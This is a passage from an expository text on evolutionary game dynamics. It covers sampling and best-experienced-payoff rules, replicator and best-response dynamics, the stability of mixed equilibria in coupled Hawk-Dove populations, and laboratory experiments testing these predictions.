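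Sampling lowers the share further because it favours strategies whose estimated payoffs vary more relative to the others. Osawa calls this effect the variance premium. Logit weights are exponential, so overestimating a strategy's payoff raises its weight by more than an equally large underestimate lowers it. With two strategies and linear payoffs, the net effect always favours the worse strategy, which is Dove at this state. Osawa's formula for the premium is a large-sample approximation, and at η = 0.1 it needs samples in the hundreds to be accurate across all states.

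Small samples can also reduce the number of equilibria. Osawa proves that with a sample size of k = 1, every game has a unique sampling logit equilibrium, and play converges to it from every starting state. The same is true for k = 2 in games with two strategies. Suppose matching on one convention gives a payoff of 2, matching on another gives 1, and a mismatch gives 0. Under exact best responses, a population can settle on either convention. With samples of two, the equilibrium is unique, and as the noise shrinks, it approaches the state in which everybody uses the better convention.

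### Best experienced payoff

Some agents know neither the payoff table nor what their opponents do, and can learn only by trying strategies. Under the best experienced payoff rule, which Osborne and Rubinstein introduced in 1998, an agent tries each strategy k times, each time against a new opponent, and adopts the one with the highest average payoff. Because the strategies face different opponents, one can have the highest average because of luck in the draw of opponents.

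With two trials each in the Hawk-Dove game, Hawk earns a total of 4, 1.5 or −1 if it meets 0, 1 or 2 Hawks, and Dove earns 2, 1 or 0. Hawk therefore wins if its trials meet no Hawks, or if they meet one and Dove's trials meet at least one. This happens with probability

(1 − y)² + 2y(1 − y)(1 − (1 − y)²).

Suppose that w = 0, that population 1 plays Hawk except for a small share ε of Doves, and that population 2 plays Dove except for a small share δ of Hawks. Under exact best responses, these exceptions would disappear. But a member of population 2 who tries Hawk twice has a chance of about 2ε of meeting a Dove. Hawk then earns 1.5 in total, while Dove almost certainly earns 0, so the agent becomes a Hawk. In the same way, about 2δ of the agents who choose a strategy in population 1 become Doves. Among agents choosing a strategy, exceptions are thus about twice as common as in the other population,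 so both shares grow. Both populations approach a mix with 58% Hawks from every starting state except the two pure ones.

Arigapudi, Heller and Schreiber's 2021 paper gives the general conditions for games in which a Hawk's gain against a Dove equals the Dove's loss. Their parameter g is the prize divided by the injury cost, so g is 2/3 in the running example.

- If every agent tries each strategy twice and g is above 1/3, the pure states are unstable, and play converges to a mix from every other state.
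- With three or more trials, the pure states are stable. If g is close enough to 1, the mix with equal shares is stable as well, for any number of trials below 20. From 20 trials on, it is unstable.

Their proof of the second result holds for g above 1 − 1/k. The paper states the bound as 1/k, which is too low because the mix is unstable with g = 0.4 and three trials. They also ran numerical tests on 360 combinations of g and sample sizes, including some where sample sizes vary within a population. Under best experienced payoff, play converged to the equal mix in about 40% of cases and to the pure states in about half. When agents instead responded to samples of opponents' actions, play converged to the pure states in 90% of cases. *Stable Mixing in Hawk–Dove Games under Best Experienced Payoff Dynamics* (Arigapudi and Heller, 2025) develops the results on trials further.

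These rest points need not be close to any Nash equilibrium. Arigapudi, Heller and Milchtaich (2021), in *Instability of Defection in the Prisoner’s Dilemma Under Best Experienced Payoff Dynamics*, study the prisoner's dilemma, where defecting always gives a higher payoff than cooperating. If agents try each action more than once and the gain from defecting is not too large, there is a globally stable state in which between 28% and 50% of agents cooperate. Cooperation survives because an agent may by chance meet cooperators when it tries cooperating and defectors when it tries defecting, and conclude that cooperating gives the higher payoff.

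### Noise levels and sample sizes as free parameters

The main objection to these models is that the modeller can choose the noise level or the sample size to get a desired result. In the Hawk-Dove game with w = 0, two trials per strategy lead both populations to 58% Hawks, but with ten trials the mix is unstable and one population ends up all Hawk and the other all Dove. Predictions can also change with small differences among agents. In one example, g = 0.25, agents respond to samples of actions, and three quarters of them observe one opponent. The pure states are stable if the rest observe two opponents and unstable if the rest observe three. If the modeller can also choose the form of the noise, the models may rule out very little. Hofbauer and Hopkins cite a result by Sandholm that any mixed equilibrium can be stable if the modeller allows a broad enough set of perturbations.

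Doubling a population's payoffs has the same effect on its logit choices as halving the noise level η, so an estimate of η from one game can be used in another only if payoffs in both games are in the same units. Nash equilibria and Cressman ESSs do not depend on the units.

One reply is that the parameters can be estimated from behaviour. Arigapudi and colleagues' 2023 paper reports that Brunner, Camerer and Goeree fitted several models to laboratory data from earlier experiments and found that samples of 3 to 12 opponents fit best, which is roughly the number people can hold in short-term memory. Best responses to samples of this size predicted behaviour better than Nash equilibrium in all the games, and at least as well as quantal response equilibrium.

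The estimates narrow the modeller's choices but do not settle which states are stable. If agents respond to samples of actions and all use the same sample size, anywhere from 3 to 12, the model predicts that two Hawk-Dove populations end up in a pure state. Arigapudi and colleagues' stronger result, that play moves to a mixed state from almost every starting point, requires many agents who observe only one opponent. They suggest producing such agents in the laboratory by reminding subjects only of their latest opponent's choice in the same game. Under best experienced payoff, whether the mixed state is stable at sample sizes in the estimated range depends on the payoffs. With three trials of each strategy, for example, it is stable at g = 0.3 and unstable at g = 0.4.

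## Whether a mixed equilibrium survives adjustment

In Hawk-Dove, the state (2/3, 2/3) is a Nash equilibrium for every w, the share of an agent's meetings that are within its own population. It passes the invasion tests only when w is above 1/2. Whether populations end up at such a mix depends on their payoffs and on how agents adjust from other states.

### Two rules of adjustment

Hofbauer and Sigmund (2003), in *Evolutionary Game Dynamics*, survey many rules of adjustment, including the two that matter most here. The first is the best-response dynamic, which Itzhak Gilboa and Akihiko Matsui proposed in 1991. Agents reconsider their strategies at random moments, on average once per unit of time, and then switch to a current best response. If ẋ^p is the rate at which population p's state changes, then

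ẋ^p ∈ m_p B^p(x) − x^p.

While a population has a single best response, it moves in a straight line towards the state in which everybody uses it, and after time t a fraction e^(−t) of the initial distance remains. The formula has "∈" instead of "=" because several directions may be possible at a tie. In one of Sandholm's examples, matching on one convention gives a payoff of 1 and matching on another gives 2, so the two tie when a third of the agents use the second convention. A population that starts exactly at this mix may stay there, or it may leave for either convention at any moment without any disturbance.

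The second rule is the replicator dynamic, under which

ẋ^p_i = x^p_i (F^p_i(x) − population p's average payoff).

The replicator dynamic describes reproduction, and also imitation if agents copy others more readily when the others' payoff advantage is larger. In a population of mass 1 with two strategies, the share h using the first strategy changes at the rate h(1 − h) times that strategy's payoff advantage. The factor h(1 − h) is small when h is near 0 or 1, where agents have few examples of the rarer strategy to copy.

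### Matching Pennies over time

In Matching Pennies, a player from population 1 wins 1 from a player from population 2 if their choices match and loses 1 if they differ. Let p and q be the shares of populations 1 and 2 that play Heads. The expected payoff to Heads minus that to Tails is 4q − 2 in population 1 and 2 − 4p in population 2, so the only equilibrium is (p, q) = (1/2, 1/2).

Suppose play starts at (0.8, 0.5). Population 2 moves towards Tails because most of its opponents play Heads. Population 1 then follows it to Tails, population 2 returns to Heads, and so on. The two rules give different paths:

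| Quarter-turns completed | Replicator dynamic (p, q) | Best-response dynamic (p, q) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | (0.80, 0.50) | (0.80, 0.50) |
| 1 | (0.50, 0.20) | (0.50, 0.31) |
| 2 | (0.20, 0.50) | (0.36, 0.50) |
| 3 | (0.50, 0.80) | (0.50, 0.61) |
| 4 | (0.80, 0.50) | (0.59, 0.50) |

Under the replicator dynamic, the growth rates of p(1 − p) and q(1 − q) always cancel, so the product p(1 − p)q(1 − q) stays at its starting value of 0.04. The path is therefore a closed loop, and play keeps returning to (0.8, 0.5).

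The equilibrium still describes the average over a circuit. The logarithm of p/(1 − p) changes at the rate 4q − 2 and returns to its starting value after each circuit, so the average of q must be 1/2. The same argument applies to p. Yearly averages would therefore show the equilibrium frequencies, although weekly records would show both populations swinging between 20% and 80%. An exercise in Sandholm's book covers the general result for random matching between two populations, where the time averages of replicator paths that stay away from the edges approach the set of Nash equilibria. The argument does not extend to three or more populations.

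Under the best-response dynamic, the path spirals inwards. Each population's best available payoff exceeds its average payoff by some amount, and the two amounts add up to |2p − 1| + |2q − 1| because the average payoffs cancel. This sum starts at 0.6 and shrinks in proportion to e^(−t), halving about every 0.7 units of time, so play converges to (1/2, 1/2).

Zusai (2020), in *Gains in evolutionary dynamics*, explains why a mixed equilibrium can survive when agents switch to best responses but not when they imitate others. When a strategy is more common than at equilibrium, its falling payoff should drive agents away from it. But imitators are also more likely to encounter and copy a common strategy, which works against the effect of payoffs. This second effect is absent when agents switch to a best response.

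The closed loops are also fragile. Hofbauer (1996), in *Evolutionary dynamics for bimatrix games*, discusses Maynard Smith's version of the replicator dynamic, which divides growth rates by the population's average payoff plus a constant. Under this version, play converges to the mixed equilibrium in games like Matching Pennies. Other changes to the speed of adjustment send almost every path to the edges. A little random switching stabilises the mixed equilibrium, and *The Stabilisation of Equilibria in Evolutionary Game Dynamics through Mutation* (2019) studies this effect in general.

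### Why the replicator dynamic cannot settle on a mix

Matching Pennies is an example of the earlier result that, without own-population effects, the replicator dynamic preserves volume, so no fully mixed state is attracting. Hofbauer credits the discovery to Ethan Akin, and it appears in a 1983 article by Ilan Eshel and Akin.

A change of coordinates makes it easiest to see why volume stays constant. Let u = ln(p/(1 − p)) and v = ln(q/(1 − q)). In Matching Pennies, u changes at the rate 4q − 2, which depends only on v, and v changes at the rate 2 − 4p, which depends only on u. A small cloud of starting states covers some area of the plane with axes u and v.

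1. All points at the same height v move sideways at the same speed, so the sideways motion shifts each horizontal slice of the cloud without shortening it.
2. All points with the same u move up or down at the same speed, so the vertical motion does not shorten the vertical slices either.
3. The cloud may therefore shear and bend, but its area stays constant.
4. If (1/2, 1/2) attracted all nearby states, a small cloud around it would shrink to a point, which is impossible.

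The argument requires only that a population's payoffs do not depend on its own state. It works for any number of populations. With more strategies, each coordinate is the logarithm of the ratio of a strategy's share to the share of a reference strategy, and volume replaces area.

Near a rest point, the motion is approximately linear, and each eigenvalue is the growth rate of a particular kind of disturbance. If all the eigenvalues have negative real parts, nearby states return to the rest point. If any has a positive real part, most nearby states move away. A nonzero imaginary part means that the disturbance rotates.

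With two populations and no own-population effects, Hofbauer shows that each eigenvalue λ at a fully mixed equilibrium comes with its opposite, −λ. In Matching Pennies the eigenvalues are i and −i, so disturbances rotate without growing or shrinking. In the Battle of the Sexes, they are 1.2 and −1.2 at the equilibrium where 3/5 of the opera fans and 2/5 of the film fans go to the opera. If both groups drift towards the opera together, the deviation doubles about every 0.6 units of time. The two groups end up all at the opera or all at the cinema.

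When each population has three strategies, rotation around a mixed equilibrium is weaker evidence of stability. Hofbauer shows that, except in special games, paths near such an equilibrium slowly drift away from it. The only mixed equilibria he knew to be stable, meaning that nearby paths stay nearby, were those of rescaled zero-sum games, in which one population's gain is a fixed multiple of the other's loss. He left open whether there were others.

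### Three populations in a ring

A mixed equilibrium does not always survive best-response adjustment either. In Mismatching Pennies, another of Sandholm's examples, each member of population 1 gets 1 for choosing differently from an opponent in population 2 and 0 otherwise. Population 2 tries to differ from population 3 in the same way, and population 3 from population 1. In the only Nash equilibrium, every population is split evenly between heads and tails.

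Under the best-response dynamic, almost every path approaches a closed loop with six straight sides. On this loop, the share of each population playing Heads varies between about 19% and 81%, and one lap takes about 2.9 units of time. Under the replicator dynamic, almost every path spirals out towards the edges of the cube of possible states.

Sandholm proves that a smooth rule also fails if each population responds only to its own payoffs and its own state, and if behaviour under the rule stops exactly at Nash equilibria.

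1. Change population 3's payoffs slightly, so that its strategies tie when 51% of population 1 play Heads instead of 50%. The equilibrium becomes (0.51, 0.5, 0.5).
2. Population 1 must be at rest at this new equilibrium. Its own payoffs are the same as before, so it is also at rest at (0.51, 0.5, 0.5) in the original game.
3. So if population 1's share of Heads deviates slightly from one half while the others stay put, population 1 does nothing to correct it. The same is true for the other two populations.
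4. The sum of the eigenvalues equals the sum of these three self-corrections, which is zero. Unless some eigenvalue has a real part of exactly zero, at least one has a positive real part, and the equilibrium is unstable.

From almost every starting state, no rule of this kind leads to the game's only equilibrium. The game has no strict equilibrium, and its only block closed under best replies is the whole game, so the rest of the theory offers little help and an observer could at most predict the cycle.

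### What own-population effects change

The volume argument fails when agents also meet members of their own population. In the coupled Hawk-Dove game, the logarithm of h1/(1 − h1) changes at the rate 1 − 1.5w h1 − 1.5(1 − w)h2. When w is above zero, this rate falls as h1 rises, so points with more Hawks move up this scale more slowly than points with fewer, and a cloud of points shrinks in volume.

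A shrinking cloud need not close in on the mix, however. It can become longer in one direction while it becomes thinner in another. To see which happens, let d1 and d2 be small deviations from (2/3, 2/3). Since h(1 − h) is 2/9 there, the replicator dynamic gives

ḋ1 = −(1/3)(w d1 + (1 − w) d2) and ḋ2 = −(1/3)(w d2 + (1 − w) d1).

If both populations deviate by the same amount, d1 = d2, the deviation shrinks at the rate 1/3. If they deviate by equal amounts in opposite directions, d1 = −d2, it changes at the rate −(2w − 1)/3. The eigenvalues are therefore −1/3 and −(2w − 1)/3, so the mixed equilibrium attracts nearby states only when w is above 1/2. A difference between the populations halves in about 3.5 units of time at w = 0.8 and doubles about every 10 at w = 0.4.

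When w is between 1/3 and 1/2, play settles at a hybrid equilibrium, in which one population is all Hawk and the other mixes. At (1, 1 − 1/(3w)), the eigenvalues are

−(1 − 2w)/(2w) and −(3w − 1)/(6w).

The first rate is how fast stray Doves disappear from population 1, where Hawk is strictly better. The second is how fast population 2 returns to its mix. If population 2 has too many Hawks, they meet each other more often and earn less than the Doves, so their share falls. Population 1 cannot disturb this correction, because its members have no reason to switch from Hawk. The first rate reaches zero at w = 1/2, where Hawk no longer has an advantage in population 1, and the second reaches zero at w = 1/3, where population 2 has no Hawks left.

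Benndorf and colleagues derive the eigenvalues for every rest point of the game. For three values of w they are:

| w | State | Eigenvalues | Attracts nearby states? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | (2/3, 2/3) | −0.33 and +0.20 | no |
| 0.2 | (1, 0) | −0.70 and −0.20 | yes |
| 0.4 | (2/3, 2/3) | −0.33 and +0.07 | no |
| 0.4 | (1, 1/6) | −0.25 and −0.08 | yes |
| 0.8 | (2/3, 2/3) | −0.33 and −0.20 | yes |

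The best-response dynamic leads to the same states. Suppose that w = 0.4 and play starts at (0.70, 0.63), a little away from the symmetric mix. Hawk is better in population 1 and Dove in population 2, so the state first heads towards (1, 0). After about 0.08 units of time, Hawk and Dove tie in population 2. If all of that population's revising agents then chose the same strategy, the other strategy would become better. The state therefore moves along the line where the two strategies tie in population 2, while population 1 continues towards all Hawk, and ends at (1, 1/6).

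Under the best-response dynamic, populations can also reach a mixed equilibrium in finite time. If w = 0.8 and 90% of each population are initially Hawks, every revising agent chooses Dove, and both populations reach two thirds Hawks after 0.3 units of time. Under the replicator dynamic, they would approach that mix but never reach it.

### Stability and the choice of payoff units

The linear test favors Cressman's definition over Taylor's in this two-population game. Multiplying population 2's payoffs by a positive number k changes the speed of its replicator motion, but (2/3, 2/3) still attracts nearby states exactly when w is above 1/2. Cressman's threshold likewise stays the same, whereas Taylor's changes with k. Sandholm attributes to Cressman the result that, in two-population games with linear payoffs, every Cressman ESS is asymptotically stable under the replicator dynamic. *Evolutionarily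 stable strategy in asymmetric games* (2024) conjectures that the same is true of mixed states when agents interact in larger groups, where payoffs are not linear. A numerical search found no counterexample.

With three populations, a Cressman ESS can be unstable under the replicator dynamic. In the ring of three Hawk-Dove populations, the state with two thirds Hawks everywhere is a Cressman ESS for every positive w. Its eigenvalues are −1/3 and a pair with real part (1 − 3w)/6, which is positive when w is below 1/3, so play then spirals away from the state. The state fails Taylor's condition at exactly these values of w.

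### Contractive games

Linear tests cover only states close to the equilibrium. Hofbauer and Sandholm (2009), in *Stable Games and their Dynamics*, identify a class of games in which play converges from everywhere. They call a game stable, and later work calls it contractive, if

(y − x)·(F(y) − F(x)) ≤ 0 for all social states x and y.

A game is contractive if, whenever agents move from x to y, the strategies they move to gain no more payoff in total than the strategies they leave. It is strictly contractive if they gain less whenever x and y differ, and null stable if the two gains are always equal.

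In Matching Pennies, if the shares of Heads change by d1 and d2, the two populations' terms are 4d1d2 and −4d1d2, which cancel, so the game is null stable. In the coupled Hawk-Dove game, payoffs are linear, so the total for a move between any two states equals Taylor's sum for the same move from (2/3, 2/3). When w is above 1/2, that sum is negative for every move, so the game is strictly contractive. The example of the two towns that share a motorway is also strictly contractive, because extra drivers slow whichever road they join.

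A strictly contractive game has only one equilibrium. If x and y were both equilibria, then (y − x)·F(x) ≤ 0 and (x − y)·F(y) ≤ 0. Adding the two inequalities gives (y − x)·(F(y) − F(x)) ≥ 0, which contradicts strictness unless x = y.

A game cannot be strictly contractive without own-population effects. With two populations and no such effects, every term in the total is a product of one population's move and the other's, so reversing population 1's move while keeping population 2's reverses the sign of the total. In a contractive game both totals must be at most zero, so both are zero. Hofbauer and Sandholm extend the proof to any number of populations, one population at a time. Games without own-population effects can therefore be null stable at best, like Matching Pennies, and most are not contractive.

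In every contractive game, the best-response dynamic converges to the set of Nash equilibria from every starting state. The proof tracks the total that agents could gain by switching to their best responses at current payoffs, the same quantity that fell steadily in Matching Pennies. As agents switch, fewer are left who could gain, which reduces the total at a rate equal to the total itself. Switching also changes payoffs, but in a contractive game this can't increase the total, so it shrinks at least as fast as e^(−t). Chen, Kizilkale and Arcak (2024), in *Solving Monotone Variational Inequalities with Best Response Dynamics*, prove convergence for a wider class of problems, such as traffic with capacity limits on some roads. They also show that, under a slightly stronger form of strictness, play stays within a bounded distance of the equilibrium if errors in payoffs or in the motion are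 bounded, and converges if the errors fade.

Changing the units of a population's payoffs does not change its best responses, so it is enough for a game to be contractive after some rescaling of the populations' payoffs. For example, Hawk-Dove with w = 0.53 is not contractive when population 2's payoffs are multiplied by 4, but dividing those payoffs by 4 makes it contractive.

Hofbauer and Sandholm find similar convergence for several other rules, but not for every rule that responds to payoffs. They construct one that always moves in a direction correlated with payoffs but fails to converge in some contractive games. Convergence is easier to obtain in potential games, because any rule with this correlation raises the potential. Zusai restores convergence by requiring each agent's switches to be optimal given some cost of switching and some limit on which strategies are available. Imitation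 does not meet this requirement, because a strategy's popularity affects how often agents adopt it.

### How often a mix attracts in random games

Examples can't tell how common attracting mixes are. *Equilibrium Statistics and Stability in Random Two-Population and Three-Population Evolutionary Games*, by Zhao Song, Manh Hong Duong and The Anh Han, draws games at random and works out the probability of each kind of rest point under the replicator dynamic. Every population has two strategies, agents meet members of all populations with equal weight, and each entry in the payoff tables is an independent draw from a standard normal distribution. The study derives most of the probabilities exactly and checks them on a million simulated games per setting. Combining them gives these averages per game:

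| Populations that mix | Rest points, two populations | Attracting, two populations | Rest points, three populations | Attracting, three populations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 4.00 | 1.00 | 8.00 | 1.00 |
| one | 1.33 | 0.33 | 3.21 | 0.40 |
| two | 0.22 | 0.05 | 0.77 | 0.10 |
| three | | | 0.09 | 0.01 |

With two populations, a fully mixed rest point exists in 21.6% of games and attracts nearby states in 5.4%. About 4% of attracting states are fully mixed, and 24% are hybrids. With three populations, a fully mixed rest point exists in 9.2% of games and attracts nearby states in about 1%.

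For two populations, exactly a quarter of the rest points of each kind are attracting. This is because reversing the sign of all of one population's payoffs reverses that population's motion but leaves the rest points in place. Each game therefore belongs to a group of four equally likely games with the same rest points, and each rest point is attracting in exactly one of them.

Several attracting states exist in 34.6% of games with two populations and 41.4% of games with three. In these games, predicting which state play will reach requires knowing where it began, even for someone who knows the payoffs exactly. Fewer than 1% of two-population games and 1.3% of three-population games have no attracting state.

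The numbers depend on what the study draws at random. If it draws the coefficients of the equations of motion instead of the payoffs, a fully mixed rest point exists in only 8.3% of two-population games. Real games are also not random draws. On roads and feeding grounds, crowding makes popular choices less appealing, which favours mixed equilibria that attract nearby states. Such equilibria cannot occur when individuals meet only members of other populations.

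The study also considers each kind of effect alone. Without own-population effects, a fully mixed rest point exists in a quarter of games and is never an attractor. When agents meet only their own population, such a point also exists in a quarter of games and is an attractor in a quarter of those. Hybrids have probability zero in the first case but are common in the second.

In a third case, only meetings inside population 1 affect payoffs. Members of population 2 always earn the same, so adjustment never changes that population's state, while population 1 may settle on a mix. The combined states where population 1 has settled form a line, with one point for each possible state of population 2. The line attracts nearby states, but no single point on it attracts all the states around it, because nothing returns population 2 to its old state after a disturbance.

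The coupled Hawk-Dove game has such a line at w = 1/2, where every state with h1 + h2 = 4/3 is an equilibrium and none is an ESS. Both populations face the same share of Hawks, so the odds of Hawk to Dove change by the same factor in each, and the ratio between the two odds stays constant. Play that starts at (0.6, 0.6) therefore ends at (2/3, 2/3), while play that starts at (0.9, 0.3), with the same h1 + h2, ends at (14/15, 2/5).

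## What experiments with one and two populations found

In Hawk-Dove, the usual adjustment rules predict that a population whose members meet only each other will settle at a mix of Hawks and Doves. When members of one population meet only members of another, the rules predict that one population will become Hawks and the other Doves. The payoffs are the same in both cases, so an experimenter can test the predictions by changing only who meets whom.

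Early tests were inconclusive. In Daniel Friedman's 1996 experiment, subjects played each game for 10 to 16 rounds and all chose at the same time. Two Hawk-Dove populations came within one player of the predicted pure equilibrium in only 14% of cases, and stayed within two players of the mixed equilibrium in 81%. The games may have had too few rounds to test a prediction about the long run.

### The same people in one population and in two

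Ryan Oprea, Keith Henwood and Friedman gave play more time to settle in *Separating the Hawks from the Doves* (2011). They ran eight sessions with undergraduates at the University of California, Santa Cruz, seven with 12 people and one with 10. When two Hawks met, each got 0, and when two Doves met, each got 9. When a Hawk met a Dove, the Hawk got 15 and the Dove got 3. These are the payoffs of the running example on a different scale.

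Each session had 20 periods of 120 seconds. Subjects could switch between the two strategies, neutrally labeled A and B, at any moment and as often as they liked. Payoffs accrued continuously. Each subject's screen showed their own payoff next to their opponents' average choice and average payoff.

In ten of the periods, every subject played against all the others in the session at once. In the other ten, subjects were split into two populations of six (five in the small session), and each played against everyone in the other population. Half the sessions began with one arrangement and half with the other. Subjects knew that both arrangements existed but not which one was in force, so they could not agree to behave differently when it changed. At the start of each period, the software assigned each subject a random strategy.

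Oprea, Henwood and Friedman estimated these values for the end of a period:

| | One population, predicted | One population, observed | Two populations, predicted | Two populations, observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of Hawks overall | 67% | 69% | 50% | 58% |
| Gap between the two groups' Hawk shares | 21 points | 23 points | 100 points | 60 points |
| Total payoff, as a share of the maximum | 56% | 55% | 100% | 77% |
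| Gini coefficient (0 if all earn the same) | 0 | 0.04 | 0.33 | 0.28 |

When everybody plays everybody, the division into two groups has no meaning, but chance alone would produce a gap of about 21 points between them if each of 12 people were a Hawk with probability two thirds. The one-population results are therefore about as close to the mixed equilibrium as they can be with so few people. With 12 people the equilibrium is exactly 8 Hawks, and with 10 it is 6 or 7.

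With two populations, play moved decisively towards a pure equilibrium but did not reach it. On average, about one member of the more hawkish population still played Dove, and one or two members of the other still played Hawk. The gap between the two populations' rates of playing Hawk grew from about 33 to 60 percentage points in two minutes and was still widening when the period ended. At that pace, it would have taken almost three more minutes to reach 100. Even so, the same people, facing the same payoffs, separated when they were in two populations and not when they were in one, although separation left half of them with a fifth of what the other half earned.

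### Who does the mixing

Oprea, Henwood and Friedman also recorded each person's choices, which show whether individuals randomised or specialised. The 2010 working-paper version of *Separating the Hawks from the Doves* classifies subjects as specialists if they spent at least 80% of a period on one strategy. Over the last five periods of each arrangement, about half of all subjects were specialists.

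Specialising was more common among Hawks. Of the subjects who mostly played Hawk, half were specialists in the one-population experiments and about two thirds in the two-population experiments. Fewer than a fifth of those who mostly played Dove kept to it for 90% of the period. The rest switched often, so in any given second roughly 10% of subjects changed strategy. The mix of Hawk and Dove therefore came mainly from different subjects specialising in different strategies, though a minority kept switching.

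In the single population, only about 60% of subjects were using the better strategy at any moment, barely more than the 50% expected from random choice. This isn't evidence against equilibrium, because Hawk and Dove earn almost the same payoff near the equilibrium mix, which leaves little to gain from choosing correctly. The figure rose to about 80% in the two-population periods, where a wrong choice lowered a subject's payoff more.

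### Which population becomes the Hawks

In theory, either population could end up with the higher payoffs, depending on the starting state. If one population begins with more than two thirds Hawks and the other with fewer, the incentives drive them further apart. If both begin on the same side of two thirds, the outcome depends on which population crosses that threshold first.

Oprea, Henwood and Friedman could test this because the starts were random. In 71 of the 72 two-population periods that followed another two-population period, play ended with one population above two thirds and the other below.

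- When the random start put the populations on opposite sides of two thirds, in the same roles as at the end of the previous period, they finished in those roles in 17 of 19 periods.
- When it reversed the roles, the old ones returned in only 9 of 20 periods.
- When both populations started on the same side, the old roles returned in 16 of 19.

The starting state mattered where the theory says it should, but earlier play also mattered. A rule under which agents respond only to the current state cannot account for a population remembering that it played Hawk two minutes earlier. The populations kept the same members throughout a session, which probably strengthened the effect of earlier play.

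### Between one population and two

Benndorf and colleagues tested the cases in between in 2016. Their coupling parameter κ is the weight on meetings with the other population, so it equals 1 − w. Subjects play only within their own population at κ = 0 and only against the other population at κ = 1. With the same payoffs as in Santa Cruz, the replicator dynamic predicts the mix (2/3, 2/3) for κ below 1/2, a hybrid state for κ between 1/2 and 2/3, and one all-Hawk and one all-Dove population for κ above 2/3.

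The experiment took place in Düsseldorf in 2015, with 144 subjects in six sessions of 24. The subjects in each session formed two populations of 12 and played under six values of κ, from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.2, for 210 seconds each. The order of the values varied between sessions, and the software reshuffled the populations before each treatment. Subjects saw one payoff table for their own population and one for the other, along with the current share of Hawks in each.

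Benndorf and colleagues treated the last 60 seconds as settled behaviour. They measured separation, which is the share of Hawks in the more hawkish population minus the share in the other:

| κ | w | Predicted state | Predicted separation | Observed separation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0.2 and 0.4 | 1, 0.8 and 0.6 | (2/3, 2/3) | 0 | 0 to 0.13 |
| 0.6 | 0.4 | (1, 1/6) | 0.83 | 0.13 to 0.65, average 0.29 |
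| 0.8 | 0.2 | (1, 0) | 1 | 0.70 to 0.95 in five sessions, 0.45 in one |
| 1 | 0 | (1, 0) | 1 | average 0.93 |

The results broadly matched the theory. Play within each population kept the two populations from separating as much, because a population's surplus Hawks then hurt its own members. Separation was significantly higher at κ = 0.6 than at 0.4, and significantly higher again at 0.8 (p = 0.031 for both comparisons). This is the lowest p-value the test can give with six sessions, and it means that separation rose in every session at each step.

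The theory's predictions were least accurate in the hybrid region. At κ = 0.6, three sessions had separations of about 0.15, hardly different from those in treatments where theory predicts none, and only one session came near the hybrid state. The value of κ at which the populations began to separate seems to have varied between sessions. On this evidence, the hybrid equilibrium predicts the direction in which behaviour moves better than where it settles.

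### How much noise explains

Ismael Martínez Martínez (2016), in *Three essays on equilibrium selection with coupled populations*, re-analysed the Düsseldorf data with logit choice, under which agents usually but not always pick the better strategy. This noise lowers the share of Hawks at the mix and delays separation until κ is well above 1/2. Both effects appeared in the data. For κ up to 0.4, the average share of Hawks was 58.3%, and all 36 measurements (two populations, three treatments, six sessions) were below two thirds.

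The noise level that best fits the whole data set corresponds to η ≈ 0.066 in the running example's payoffs. At this noise level and κ = 0.6, the logit equilibrium has about 78% Hawks in one population and 50% in the other. This separation of 0.28 is almost exactly the observed average. But at the same noise level, the symmetric mix has 64% Hawks, not 58%.

Lowering the share of Hawks to 58% would take an η of about 0.37, but once η exceeds about 0.36, two populations that meet only each other no longer separate. In the experiment they separated by 0.93. A single noise level can therefore explain the weak separation at κ = 0.6 or the shortage of Hawks, but not both. Best experienced payoff with two trials of each strategy does give 58% Hawks, but it also keeps two populations that meet only each other at that mix, whereas in the experiment they separated.

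The shortage of Hawks may not be caused by the game itself, because the single populations in Santa Cruz ended at 69% Hawks with the same payoffs.

### Forty-eight coupled games

Benndorf, Martínez-Martínez and Normann (2021) extended the test to symmetric two-strategy games in general. Under the replicator dynamic, these games fall into ten regions with different stable states, some of them hybrid. The experiment used 48 variants of coupled games, again in continuous time.

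Behaviour largely agreed with the theory, but the departures were systematic. Play settled further from the predicted state when that state's eigenvalues were smaller in absolute size, which means deviations from it shrink more slowly. If mistakes, curiosity or spite push a population away from equilibrium at a steady rate e, and incentives pull it back at r times its distance from equilibrium, the two rates balance at a distance of e/r. Halving r therefore doubles the distance.

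The 2016 data fit this account. At the states predicted for κ = 1, 0.8 and 0.6, the slower of the two rates of return is 0.50, 0.20 and 0.08, respectively. Average separation fell short of the prediction by 0.07 at κ = 1 and by 0.54 at κ = 0.6. A theorem that a state attracts nearby play establishes only that the eigenvalues have the right sign, but their size appears to matter nearly as much for predicting what people do.

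Martínez Martínez's dissertation covers a wider family of games, in which the game within a population can differ from the game between populations. For example, members of a group might face a free-rider problem among themselves and a Hawk-Dove conflict with their neighbours. The replicator dynamic allows up to 21 patterns of equilibrium selection as κ changes, but only four remain with logit noise. If people are as noisy as the Düsseldorf subjects, many of the finer distinctions between these patterns may be impossible to observe.

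### What small groups and full information do to the result

The theory assumes that no single agent can noticeably change the state. But one person's switch changes the share of Hawks by 17 percentage points in a population of six and by 8 in a population of 12, and everyone in the other population sees the change on their screens.

This gives the losing side a reason to rebel. In the Santa Cruz game, a Dove facing only Hawks earns 3. If at least five of the six Doves switched to Hawk, their opponents would do better by switching to Dove. Each rebel would earn nothing until then, but 15 if the opponents did switch. Compared with staying Dove, a rebel would make up the earnings lost in thirty seconds of fighting in under eight seconds at 15.

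Benndorf and colleagues think some subjects reasoned this way, since the Dove populations strayed further from their predicted strategy than the Hawk populations did. In some sessions at κ = 0.8, the populations swapped roles several times. Oprea, Henwood and Friedman suspected similar "vendettas", because the share of Hawks jumped early in each two-population period and then fell.

A simpler explanation is carelessness. At the pure equilibrium, a Hawk who switches to Dove loses 6 and a Dove who switches to Hawk loses 3, so Doves should make more careless mistakes. But carelessness alone does not easily explain the repeated swaps of roles. Experiments with much larger populations could distinguish the two explanations, because rebellion should fade as each person's influence shrinks, while mistakes should not.

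Short periods are another limitation. When populations met only each other, separation reached 0.60 after 120 seconds in Santa Cruz and averaged 0.93 in the last minute of 210-second periods in Düsseldorf. The Düsseldorf populations were also twice as large, so the difference in separation could be due to either time or population size.

The most serious objection, from Arigapudi and colleagues, is that the screens in both studies showed the exact current payoff of each strategy, which makes it easy to move towards the better one. They predict that if subjects saw only the behaviour of their own opponent, two populations could instead settle at a mix of strategies, at least when the prize is large relative to the cost of injury. But they also cite an experiment by Daniel Stephenson (2019) on games between attackers and defenders, in which 10–20% of subjects moved from a better strategy to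 a worse one even though the screen displayed the payoffs.

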